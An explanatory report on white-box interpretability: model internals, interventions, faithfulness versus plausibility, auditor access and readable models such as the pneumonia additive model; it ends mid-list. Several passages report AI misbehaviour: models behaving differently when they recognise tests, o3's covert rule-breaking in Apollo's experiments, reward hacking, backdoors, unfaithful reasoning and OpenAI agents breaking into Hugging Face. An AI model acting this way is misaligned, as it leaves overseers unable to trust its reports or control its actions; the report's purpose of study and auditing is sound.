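# White-box explanations of AI models: what descriptions of a model's internals show, and their use in debugging and monitoring

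## What happens inside a trained model, and who can see it

A white-box explanation uses a trained model's internal operations to describe how it turns an input into an output. The alternative is to infer this from outside, by giving the model inputs and studying its outputs. Developers want white-box explanations so that they can find out why a model behaved unexpectedly, or get a warning before a deployed model does so. An explanation is useful only if it is true of the model, a property the literature calls faithfulness, and this is harder to establish than it sounds.

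### Weights, layers and activations

A neural network takes in numbers, multiplies and adds them in stages called layers, and outputs numbers. The multipliers are called weights, and they stay fixed once training ends. The numbers a layer computes for a given input are its activations, which change with the input.

A network can be small enough to work through in one's head. Suppose a lender scores loan applicants with a model whose middle layer computes two numbers:

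- h1 = max(0, income − debt)
- h2 = 1 if the applicant's postcode is on a certain list, and 0 if it is not

The last layer then computes score = 2·h1 − 3·h2. The 2 and −3 are weights, and h1 and h2 are activations. The "max(0, …)" part replaces any negative result with zero.

Two people apply, each with an income of 5 and a debt of 2, so h1 is 3 for both. The first lives outside the listed postcodes and scores 2×3 − 3×0 = 6. The second lives in one of them and scores 2×3 − 3×1 = 3.

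An outsider who sees only the scores learns that two people with the same finances scored 6 and 3. That is grounds for suspicion, but anything else on the form could have caused the gap. An insider can see that the second applicant's h2 is 1 and that the model multiplies it by −3, which accounts for the three-point gap exactly. The insider can check this explanation by running the model again on the same form and overwriting h2 with 0 just before the last layer, which brings the second applicant's score back to 6.

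Researchers call that step an intervention. They change an internal value and observe what happens to the output. Interventions matter because reading internal values alone can mislead. If the last weight had been 0 instead of −3, h2 would still have been 1 for the second applicant, so anyone inspecting the activations would still have found the postcode there, but it would not have affected the loan decision.

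The outsider could also have caught the fault by submitting the same form twice with different postcodes, but would have had to think of varying the postcode and then choose one on the list. Tests can also mislead in less obvious ways. If a tester takes a few applicants with a debt of 5 and raises their income from 2 to 4, the score does not change, because h1 is zero throughout. A tester who stopped there would wrongly conclude that the model ignores income.

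The example is unrealistic in one respect, because h2 came with the name "postcode flag" and the numbers inside a trained network have no such labels.

### How a language model produces the next word

Most current language models use a design called the transformer, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain step by step in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. The model splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up each token in a large table to get a vector (a list of numbers). Each position in the text then has its own running vector, called the residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds to.

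A layer contains two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions. For the current position it computes how much weight to give to that position and to each earlier one, takes a weighted mix of what it finds there, and adds the result to the current stream. It does this several times in parallel, through separate units called attention heads. The feed-forward block then works on one position at a time: it multiplies the vector by a table of weights, puts each result through a simple function such as the loan model's "max(0, …)", multiplies by a second table, and adds the outcome back. In short form, for the vector x at one position:

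- x after attention = x + attention(x and the earlier positions)
- x after the layer = x after attention + feedforward(x after attention)

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more table, which gives a raw score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns those scores into probabilities that sum to one. The model picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the process for the next token.

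Ferrando and colleagues illustrate this with the phrase "A report about the Impressionists has". Why "has" and not "have"? The nearest noun is plural. The residual stream at that position began as the vector for "Impressionists" (or for its last piece), so whatever marks the subject as singular must have come from an earlier position, and attention is the only block that can bring it. From outside, one sees that the model gets the grammar right. With the internals to hand, one can ask which heads carried the information and what the model predicts without them. The additive design helps here. Apart from a rescaling step, the final score for "has" is a sum with one term for the starting vector, one for each attention head and one for each feed-forward block, so a researcher can print the terms and see which are large. (The terms show direct contributions only. An early block can also matter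 by changing what a later one does.)

### Where the weights come from

An automatic procedure sets a model's weights, rather than a person entering them by hand. In pretraining, the procedure starts from random values and adjusts them over an enormous body of text so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. Fine-tuning continues the adjustment on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to users' questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring system rewards some attempts more than others, and the procedure adjusts the weights to make the better-rewarded behaviour more likely. The developer chooses the reward but not how the model earns it, so the procedure reinforces successful cheating as well as honest work.

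No one decides at any stage what a given activation should stand for. The blog Astral Codex Ten repeats the common phrase that such models are "grown, not built". It notes that whoever runs the model can see all of its neurons (the single values inside the feed-forward blocks, like h1), all the connections between them, and which neurons are active on a given question. But there are millions of neurons and trillions of connections, and their arrangement makes no obvious sense.

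### What testers can learn from outside

A black-box method uses only a model's inputs and outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of access in AI auditing, treats black-box access as the minimum any auditor should have, because black-box tests work on any model regardless of its internals, queries are easy to repeat, and the results show how the actual system behaves.

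Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, accept that querying a model is useful but argue that it soon reaches its limits. There are so many possible inputs that testers must rely on hunches about which ones matter, and their findings partly reflect those hunches. Someone testing a loan model, for example, could miss a fault that affects only certain postcodes because they never tried one of them. Ordinary test sets are especially likely to miss some failures, such as backdoors, where a model misbehaves only when a particular trigger appears in the input.

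Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. This text is part of the model's output, generated token by token like the answer, so reading it counts as a black-box method. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies it that way. A tester can use the chain of thought to tell a model that cannot do a task from one that declines to.

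But a model's written reasoning may not mention everything that shaped its answer. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) focuses on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. It cites Anthropic's analysis of its model Claude Mythos Preview, which put evaluation awareness that the model wrote down at 0.8%, and awareness detected only by tools applied to its activations at 6.5%. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, since it evaluates models professionally and is arguing for more access, and the larger figure depends on the tools' accuracy. Even so, evaluation awareness weakens the best argument for black-box testing, because if a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its test results are not a fair sample of how it behaves in use.

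There is some direct evidence that a model's reasoning about being tested affects its behavior. In a project with OpenAI, Apollo edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's model o3. Removing the passages about being tested raised the rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules, from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. The experiment works like setting h2 to 0, but it changes text instead of an activation. Outside testers with ordinary access cannot run it, because they cannot rewrite a model's reasoning halfway through.

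### What white-box access adds

White-box access is the ability to read, and usually to change, a model's weights and activations. It lets an investigator do to a language model what the insider did to the loan model. The investigator can also compute gradients, which measure how much the output would change if an internal number changed slightly (for h2 in the loan model, the gradient is −3). Casper and colleagues note that gradients make the search for inputs that break a model far more efficient, and that fine-tuning can bring out abilities the model doesn't show in normal use.

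Writers draw the boundaries between white-, grey- and black-box access differently. Casper and colleagues use "grey-box" for partial views of the internals and "outside-the-box" for training data, source code and documents. Charnock and colleagues count observing activations as grey-box access and reserve "white-box" for full access, which includes the ability to change them. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), on investigating AI systems after an incident, includes the training data in white-box access.

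### Who has it

A model's developer has access to its internals, and *AI Forensics* treats the model's owner as the typical white-box investigator. A company that builds a product on someone else's model typically has its own logs and prompts but can't see the model's internals. A regulator who investigates after an incident starts with only inputs and outputs.

Anyone with the hardware to run an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, can have white-box access to it. They can download the file and read and overwrite any activation. Developers who publish the weights often do not publish the training data, however. Casper and colleagues note that most academic work on evaluating AI systems has historically used openly available models.

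Outsiders can examine the internals of the leading companies' closed models only as far as the developers allow. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) described third parties' access to model internals in January 2026 as "currently highly limited". Developers have some reason for caution. Charnock and colleagues point out that someone with activations and gradients may be able to reconstruct parts of the model, possibly even its weights, although they think that controlled interfaces or on-site work can reduce the risk. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is also less specific about access for external evaluators than for a company's own. According to Apollo, the Code includes activations and gradients, where appropriate, in adequate access for in-house evaluators. Charnock and colleagues note that it provides for "appropriate" access for external evaluators without spelling out what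 that means in practice.

Outside access to AI models has widened during 2026, but mostly not to their internals. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, use their most capable internal models and read the raw written reasoning. This access was generous but still black-box. In October, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic went further and gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same system access as its own risk assessment teams. They still had no access to model architecture, the plan of how the layers fit together.

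OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering four outside organisations. Depending on the assessment, they may receive source code, training data, monitoring systems, and checkpoints (saved copies of a model from different points in training), according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have very narrow scopes and no access to the company's internal messages.

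### Why a developer with an unexplained failure wants it

Suppose the second applicant complains to the lender. The developer could add a rule that raises the score in similar cases, or fine-tune the model on corrected examples until the complaint goes away. Either might leave the −3 in place for postcodes that nobody tested. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows an audit's tests can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the flaw in its reasoning. Someone who has found h2 can set its weight to 0, which fixes the problem for every listed postcode at once.

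In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wanted to know whether particular reinforcement learning runs had reinforced misbehaviour of this kind, whether it had emerged suddenly, and whether the planned countermeasures would address its cause. Answering the first two questions probably requires training data and checkpoints as well as the finished weights, and only the developer is sure to have all of these.

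One of OpenAI's four agreements directly concerns model internals. Goodfire, a company that makes interpretability tools, is to place researchers at OpenAI to analyse what happens inside models. The main aims include training-run monitoring and debugging. OpenAI's own researchers get the findings first. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was glad of the extra help but thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work.

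## What the words transparent, white-box and descriptive mean

Three different things go by the name "white-box":

- a transparent model, which is simple enough that a person can follow how it reaches its output
- white-box access to a model's weights and activations
- a white-box explanation, which describes what those weights and activations do

The loan model with its two activations, h1 and h2, has all three properties. A person can work through it in their head, the insider can read and overwrite its values, and "h2 is 1 and the model multiplies it by −3" describes what went on inside. Other systems can have one property without another. Anyone can inspect an open-weight language model, but nobody can follow the billions of multiplications behind a single token. A lender might use a scoring formula that is simple enough to read but keep it secret from applicants.

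### Access without understanding

*Interpretability Is Not Explainability* (Porcedda, 2023) illustrates how easily access to a system can be confused with understanding it. The paper defines a system as transparent if its inner mechanism is accessible, and a white box as a fully transparent system, which by definition has maximum interpretability. Its first worked example is a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary between classes using the examples closest to that boundary. This one sorts irises into species by the size of their petals and sepals. Porcedda calls it a white box and "therefore" maximally interpretable, but then needs a separate algorithm to extract if-then rules from it before having anything to show a user. By the same reasoning, a language model with a trillion published weights would also be maximally interpretable.

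Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, start from the observation that researchers with full access to a network still typically can't say how it does what it does. They compare these researchers to a physicist who can see and move every particle in the universe but still has to work out the weather.

An auditor who asks for a "white-box" assessment and receives a file of weights can use them to produce an explanation, but doesn't have one yet.

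### What makes a model transparent

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers kept calling models interpretable without saying what they meant. He distinguished three kinds of transparency, which apply to the whole model, to its parts and to its training.

**Simulatability** means that a person could take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation in a reasonable time. This depends more on the model's size than on its type. Lipton points out that a deep enough decision tree, which classifies a case through a series of yes-or-no questions, may be less transparent than a compact neural network, even though trees have a reputation for being readable. For trees, simulatability also depends on whether a person has to step through the whole tree or only the questions used for one case. A balanced tree with a thousand nodes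 needs only nine or ten questions to classify a case, so a person could follow any single decision without taking in the whole tree.

**Decomposability** means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. A tree node labelled "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150" qualifies. The loan model qualifies only because h2 came with a name. Parts with names can still be misread. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. The weight on flu vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and immune deficiency. People at high risk of flu are more likely to get vaccinated, so without those inputs vaccination partly stands in for being at risk, and someone who reads the weight as the effect of the vaccine would get the sign wrong.

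**Algorithmic transparency** concerns the training procedure. For linear models, one can prove that training will reach a single solution, even on unseen data. Deep networks have no such guarantee. This kind of transparency gives some confidence about retraining, but it wouldn't help an applicant understand why the score was 3.

Lipton used these distinctions to qualify the common claim that linear models are more interpretable than neural networks. The claim holds for algorithmic transparency, but a linear model often needs heavily engineered inputs to perform as well as a network, and then it is no longer decomposable. With thousands of inputs, it is no longer simulatable either. Whether developers should use only transparent models for important decisions is a separate dispute.

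Lipton contrasts transparency with post-hoc explanation, which extracts useful information from a finished model without necessarily showing how it works. Examples are a written justification, a picture of what the model has learned, or a list of similar past cases. People also explain themselves this way, and Lipton observes that attributing admissions and hiring decisions to "leadership" or "originality" has often disguised discrimination.

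A white-box explanation of a language model doesn't fit neatly on either side of this division, because it comes after training but describes the model's mechanism. Lipton acknowledged that the division was not absolute, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat explanations of a trained network's mechanism as a third kind.

### Four ways to "open the black box"

*A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) found that researchers who claimed to open the black box were solving four different problems. Here, b is the opaque model and c is one that people can understand.

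- **Model explanation:** given b, find a c that mimics it across the board, such as a single decision tree that gives the same answers.
- **Outcome explanation:** given b and one case, find the reasons for that decision only.
- **Inspection:** given b, produce a picture or text that shows how it works, or why it makes some predictions more often than others.
- **Transparent box design:** skip b, and train a comprehensible c on the original data.

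A researcher can solve the model explanation, outcome explanation and inspection problems without reading the model's weights. Even "inspection" need not mean looking inside the model. Guidotti and colleagues give the example of sensitivity analysis, in which someone varies the inputs and plots how the predictions change.

To judge how well c mimics b, Guidotti and colleagues use fidelity, which they measure like accuracy but with b's answers in place of the true ones. In its simplest form:

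fidelity = (number of test cases where c and b give the same answer) ÷ (number of test cases)

An explanation can have perfect fidelity in this sense and still be false. Suppose that every past applicant from a listed postcode rented their home, and every other past applicant owned theirs. An outsider might then explain the loan model with this rule: score = 2·max(0, income − debt), minus 3 if the applicant rents. The rule reproduces every past score, so its fidelity is 100%, but the model doesn't use whether an applicant rents. If the second applicant changes "rents" to "owns" on the form, the rule predicts 6, but the model still returns 3. A reader who mistakes the rule for the model would wrongly advise that applicant to buy a home to raise their score.

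### Faithfulness and plausibility

Other writers use "fidelity" in a stronger sense. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) treats fidelity and faithfulness as one property, which is how well an explanation captures the model's true decision process. The renting rule fails by that standard. The paper also surveys the mathematical definitions in use and finds the same term used for different properties and different terms used for the same property. For example, some papers use "stability" or even "fidelity" for what another calls "robustness".

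In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished faithful explanations from plausible ones, which is the distinction that matters most for debugging. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can have either property without the other. For example, if a developer trains a second model to explain the first model's decisions in the style of human examples, its explanations will be plausible but may have nothing to do with how the first model made those decisions.

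Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. The judge may set aside an unconvincing explanation. A plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case, because the judge will rely on it.

They also show why it isn't enough to check whether explanations help people. A system could claim to highlight the words that drove a model's answer, but actually highlight random nouns and verbs when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though every highlight was false. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness altogether. People who could judge whether an explanation was faithful would already know how the model reasoned, and wouldn't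 need the explanation. They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation short enough to be useful leaves something out, and a determined critic will always find a case where it fails.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) later argued in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* that even a faithful explanation can mislead. They examined systems in which a selector picks some words from a text and a predictor classifies the text from those words alone. Researchers had called the selected words a faithful explanation because the predictor provably receives nothing else. But the selector could determine the class itself and encode it in the positions of the words, picking words near the start for one class and near the end for another. The predictor would then use the words' positions and ignore their meaning.

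To test whether this could happen, Jacovi and Goldberg trained another classifier on only the positions of the selected words, without the words themselves. On a set of news articles where guessing would be right 25% of the time, it matched the decisions of three such systems between 35% and 42% of the time. They note that this doesn't prove the predictors used the positions, only that they could have. A developer who used the highlights to sort errors into "looked at the wrong words" and "misjudged the right words" could therefore sort them wrongly. Jacovi and Goldberg propose defining faithfulness as a correct account of what caused what, and also requiring that the account work the way its readers will assume it does.

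### Descriptive and persuasive explanations

Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, classified explanations by their makers' aims. A descriptive explanation is as faithful to the model as its format allows, while a persuasive one is made less faithful to suit its readers, for example by matching their expectations or being shorter.

An explanation can be persuasive in this sense without being dishonest. Herman describes a researcher who approximates a complex model with a decision tree 40 levels deep, decides that nobody could read it, and cuts everything below the tenth level. The cut turns a descriptive explanation into a persuasive one. Herman recommends keeping the two steps separate, so that the researcher can measure how faithful the full tree is before anyone simplifies it, and then see how much faithfulness is lost.

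Whether an explanation counts as descriptive depends on how the format is defined. Herman allows a format to include a size limit, such as "decision trees of depth less than 10". The most faithful tree within that limit is then descriptive, even if it is no more accurate than one cut down from 40 levels. An explanation can also be descriptive without being accurate. If the format is a single sentence, even the most faithful sentence about a language model leaves out nearly everything.

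Herman worried more about the field as a whole. Researchers publish the methods that score best in user studies, and others copy them. People tend to trust models that match their expectations, so at some point explanations that fit a user's mistaken picture of the model will score higher than accurate ones. The published methods would then drift towards persuasion, even if every researcher acted in good faith.

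### The same answers or the same steps

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model, which is roughly what Guidotti and colleagues mean by fidelity. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's. More exactly, an explanation that computes a value sᵢ at each layer i is explanatorily faithful over a set of inputs D to the extent that sᵢ closely matches the model's activations xᵢ at every layer on those inputs.

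A table of every past loan applicant and their score is behaviourally faithful for those applicants, but it has no explanatory faithfulness because nothing in it corresponds to h1 or h2.

The stricter definition requires a match only "for inputs drawn from D". In the lender's records, a column that marks renters contains the same numbers as h2, so the renting rule would match the model's intermediate values as well as its outputs. Only a case outside those records, such as a renter in an unlisted postcode, shows that the match was an accident. The stricter definition therefore still needs inputs or interventions for which the rival accounts give different results.

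It also presupposes that there is an orderly process inside the network to match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that there is, on the grounds that networks predict unseen cases so well that it would be a miracle if their internal structure corresponded to nothing in the world. They concede that a network may have memorised some answers or may rely on a collection of faulty rules of thumb. They also conjecture, without arguing for it, that people could understand everything important that a network computes, and say that research of this kind can't succeed unless some version of this conjecture is true.

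### Interpretability, explainability and "mechanistic"

Jacovi and Goldberg use "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably, and Subhash and colleagues treat "interpretable machine learning" and "explainable AI" as synonyms. Others insist that the terms differ but disagree about how.

Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020), in *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, make explainability the broader term. In their account, an explanation is interpretable if a person can understand it, so it must be unambiguous and not too complex. A system is explainable if its explanation is both interpretable and faithful. Porcedda also treats interpretability as one part of explainability, but calls a system interpretable if one can identify a statistical or functional relation between its inputs and outputs. This definition does not refer to a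 person's understanding. An exact list of ten thousand if-then rules would therefore be highly interpretable by Porcedda's definition but hardly interpretable by that of Markus and colleagues.

They also use "transparent" in conflicting ways. For Porcedda it means that the mechanism is accessible, whereas Markus and colleagues call a model transparent if it is interpretable by itself, and add that such a model guarantees fidelity by design. Jacovi and Goldberg respond that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone verifies it. Their example is attention weights, which show how much a network draws on each earlier word. Some researchers took these weights as a built-in explanation of the network's answers, but later experiments cast doubt on that. Both positions can be right about different cases. A small decision tree is its own explanation, so the explanation can't misrepresent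 the model. Attention weights are one component of a much larger computation, so researchers need evidence that the weights reveal the reasons for its output.

The most contested word is "mechanistic". Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose that an explanation belongs to mechanistic interpretability only if it meets four conditions:

- It is about the neural network itself and not the software around it, such as the code that picks tokens or connects the network to tools.
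- It refers to things that really exist in the network.
- It follows the causes step by step, without gaps.
- Some possible result would show it to be false.

They illustrate the third condition with a metal rod that expands when heated. "All metals expand when heated" states a law but leaves out the mechanism. A mechanistic explanation would be that heated atoms vibrate more, which pushes them further apart and lengthens the rod.

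This definition excludes reading a model's chain of thought, because the whole system produces the chain by running the network many times. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say they don't mean to criticize the methods they leave out, and they admit that the restriction to the network alone reflects how the field happened to develop. One could also define the field as whatever its members do.

"White-box explanation" is the wider term because it includes partial explanations. For example, showing that the second applicant's score returns to 6 when h2 becomes 0 is a white-box explanation of the missing three points. It isn't a complete mechanistic account, because it doesn't cover how the model got from the form to h2.

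### Transparency in law and in standards

The EU AI Act requires less of a "transparent" system than any of these definitions do. Providers of high-risk systems must make them transparent enough that the organisations deploying them can interpret the output and use it appropriately, and must supply instructions for use. A separate duty requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, and neither duty requires a provider to disclose the model's weights.

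The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) comes closer to the research usage in its *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Under these principles, a system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs, the people receiving these explanations should be able to understand them, the explanations should correctly reflect the process behind the output, and the system should operate only within the limits it was designed for. NIST calls the third principle "explanation accuracy", which is close to what Jacovi and Goldberg call faithfulness. NIST also lists debugging as a possible purpose of an explanation.

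### A test for white-box explanations

None of these works offers a single test for whether something is a white-box explanation. The four questions below are this report's own combination of their definitions.

1. Does the method take the model's internals (its weights, activations or gradients) as its starting material?
2. Is the result about the process between input and output?
3. Does the method aim at fidelity, in the strong sense of capturing the model's actual process, ahead of being convincing or brief?
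4. Can someone check by intervention whether the output changes as the explanation predicts?

The intervention question comes from Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. They describe intervention as the field's usual standard of proof and value it because it doesn't rely on the explanation being tested. An explanation can pass all four questions and still be false, because the questions determine what kind of claim it is, and checking whether it is true takes further measurement.

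| Explanation | From internals? | About the process? | Aims at fidelity? | Checkable by intervention? | White-box explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, read as the model itself | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes: change a threshold and rerun | Yes, if small enough to read |
| LIME: a simple model fitted to the outputs around one input | No | No | Only to outputs | No | No |
| Gradient heat map of the input | Yes | No | Only to outputs | No: only by changing the input | No |
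| Probe: a small classifier trained to read one property from activations | Yes | In part: what is there, but not its use | In part | Yes, with an extra experiment | Not by itself |
| Attribution graph: which features influenced which others on one prompt | Yes, through a replacement model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with that caveat |
| A model's account of itself | No | In its wording | No | Only by editing the text | No |

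LIME is the clearest example of an explanation method that is not white-box. Lipton describes it as explaining a single decision by training a separate linear model to imitate the original on similar inputs. It needs only the original model's outputs, so it works on any model but does not describe the model's internals.

The heat map is harder to classify. It shows how much the output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. Computing it normally requires access to the model's gradients, so it would count as white-box if access were the only test. But an outsider could estimate the same quantities by changing the inputs slightly, one at a time, so the map contains nothing specific to the model's internals. It is also accurate only very close to one input. Lipton warns that moving a single pixel can produce a very different map. For a loan applicant whose debt exceeds their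 income, the map would correctly show no sensitivity to income, which could mislead a reader in the same way as the tester who varied only such applicants' incomes. A gradient taken at h2 instead of at the form would describe the model's internals, because it shows how one internal value affects the score.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, list three requirements for saying that a network represents a property. Its activations must contain information about the property. The network must use that information, so that removing it makes performance worse. It must also be possible to make the network misrepresent the property by inserting the corresponding activations from another input. A probe tests only the first requirement, so it would find the postcode in h2 even if the loan model gave h2 a weight of 0.

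Of the methods that work on large networks, the attribution graph has the best claim to being a white-box explanation. Šekrst and Geld describe how Anthropic researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph showed a feature (a direction in activation space that the researchers took to stand for one concept) for Texas becoming active before the answer "Austin". The researchers then suppressed that feature and inserted one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the graph had been wrong about the Texas step, the swap would probably have changed the answer in some other way or not at all.

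However, the features belonged to a replacement model, which the researchers had trained to imitate the original using parts that people can interpret. If a mechanistic explanation must refer to things that exist in the network, one could object that the Texas feature exists only in the imitation. Šekrst and Geld think the experiment reduces this problem, because the answer "Sacramento" came from the original model, but doesn't remove it.

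A model's account of itself can be inaccurate, though it may be the most tempting of the six because it is written in plain language as a description of the process. Training rewards the answer that follows the reasoning and, as Šekrst and Geld point out, doesn't require the reasoning to be an accurate report. In experiments from 2023, researchers cut a model's written reasoning short or inserted errors into it, and the answer often stayed the same. In other experiments, models acted on a hint in the prompt that their reasoning never mentioned. The written reasoning can still affect what a model does. When Apollo edited o3's reasoning, the model's rate of covert actions changed. Such edits test whether the model relies on the words, but not whether the words describe what happened inside it.

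## Models simple enough to read directly

A model that a person can follow in full is its own explanation. According to Guidotti and colleagues, researchers generally accept linear models, decision trees and rules as readable in this way. A decision tree can be rewritten as a set of if-then rules, one for each path from the top to a final answer, by joining the conditions along the path with "and". In a rule list, the rules are checked in order, and the first one that fits a case determines the answer.

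Linear models are the easiest of these to read, but they give each input a single weight. With a single weight on age, every extra year adds the same amount of risk, whether the person is 25 or 75. A generalized additive model removes this restriction by giving each input a curve instead of a weight.

### One curve per input

An additive model has the form:

g(expected outcome) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

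Each x is an input, such as age, and each f is a curve that training fits to the data. The height of the age curve at a patient's age shows how much that age contributes. β₀ is a baseline, and g converts the outcome to a scale on which contributions add up. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, that scale is the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)).

In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues used a version that also has terms for a few pairs of inputs. A reader can view each of these terms as a heat map. The loan model from earlier has this form, with one term for income and debt together and another for the postcode.

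Their main example predicts whether a patient with pneumonia will die. The baseline is about −2.197, which corresponds to a risk of one in ten. Being 86 years old adds 0.35, and a fever above 41.5°C adds a full point or more. For an 86-year-old with such a fever, taking the fever as exactly one point and everything else as zero:

- total = −2.197 + 0.35 + 1 = −0.847
- probability of death = 1/(1 + e^0.847) ≈ 30%

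Patients under 50 get −0.27 for their age, so with the same fever their total is −1.467, a risk of about 19%. The fever adds one point to both scores, but it raises the older patient's risk by 16 percentage points and the younger patient's by only 11. The curves are therefore simple to read in points but slightly harder to interpret as probabilities, which are what doctors care about.

### What the pneumonia model learned about asthma

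The pneumonia example comes from a large American project in the mid-1990s that aimed to predict which patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the rest at home. Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. But another of the project's systems, which learned readable rules, produced the rule that patients with asthma had a *lower* risk of dying from pneumonia.

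This was a true pattern in the data. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with a history of asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) later added that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have denied these patients the intensive care that had lowered their death rate.

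The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, and they knew several ways to fix it, such as retraining without the asthma column. They were worried about other patterns they hadn't found. For example, pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment, and a network might have learned that pregnancy was protective. They chose logistic regression, a linear model on the log-odds scale, even though its accuracy score on one dataset was 0.77 against the network's 0.86. The regression model had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could see the weight and change it.

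Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on data from the same project, covering 14,199 patients and 46 inputs. The model had 56 terms, one for each input and one for each of ten pairs of inputs. They also trained an additive model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The table gives each model's accuracy as AUC, the chance that it ranks a random patient who had the outcome above a random patient who didn't (guessing gives 0.5).

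| Model | Pneumonia death | Return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest (averages many trees) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees (adds up many small trees) | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The asthma curve sloped downwards, so the old problem was visible at once. Two similar problems were also visible, as chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk too. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana wrote that the 1990s neural network had probably learned the chest pain pattern as well. Nobody noticed at the time because the rule learner had produced no rule about it. The heart rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute, and the data turned out to contain no patients in that range, apparently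 because someone had coded every normal heart rate as zero.

An expert can repair an additive model by deleting a curve or redrawing it. If asthma scores −0.5 (an invented figure) and the 86-year-old with the fever has it, the predicted risk falls from 30% to 21%. Deleting the curve brings the risk back to 30%, and redrawing it to score asthma +0.5 raises the risk to 41%. Deletion has little effect on the average prediction, because each curve averages zero over the training patients. But it treats people with asthma as if they were at ordinary risk, even though their risk without hospital care is much higher. The right positive number has to come from medical judgement, since no one can ethically withhold treatment to measure it.

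Reading the asthma curve also required some medical knowledge, because nothing in the model marks the curve as an error. For some purposes it isn't one. In *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) called the unedited model good for health insurers but in need of repair before it guides treatment. Caruana and colleagues could only guess why the risk jumps at ages 67 and 86. Possible reasons include retirement, a change in how doctors treat the very old, and chance.

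### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should use readable models for decisions such as bail and medical treatment, instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. She reasons that an explanation that always matched the black box could replace it, so any simpler explanation must sometimes be wrong. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for a tenth of the people it covers, and those people cannot tell that theirs is wrong.

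This objection is strong against simple models that imitate a complicated model's outputs, which is mostly what Rudin means by explanations. It is weaker against partial descriptions of a model's internals. For example, the statement "The postcode took three points off this score" is true even though it leaves out most of the loan model.

Her second argument is that black boxes often gain nothing in accuracy. COMPAS, a secret scoring system that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, takes more than 130 factors. Rudin compares it with a list that a computer learned from data:

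1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

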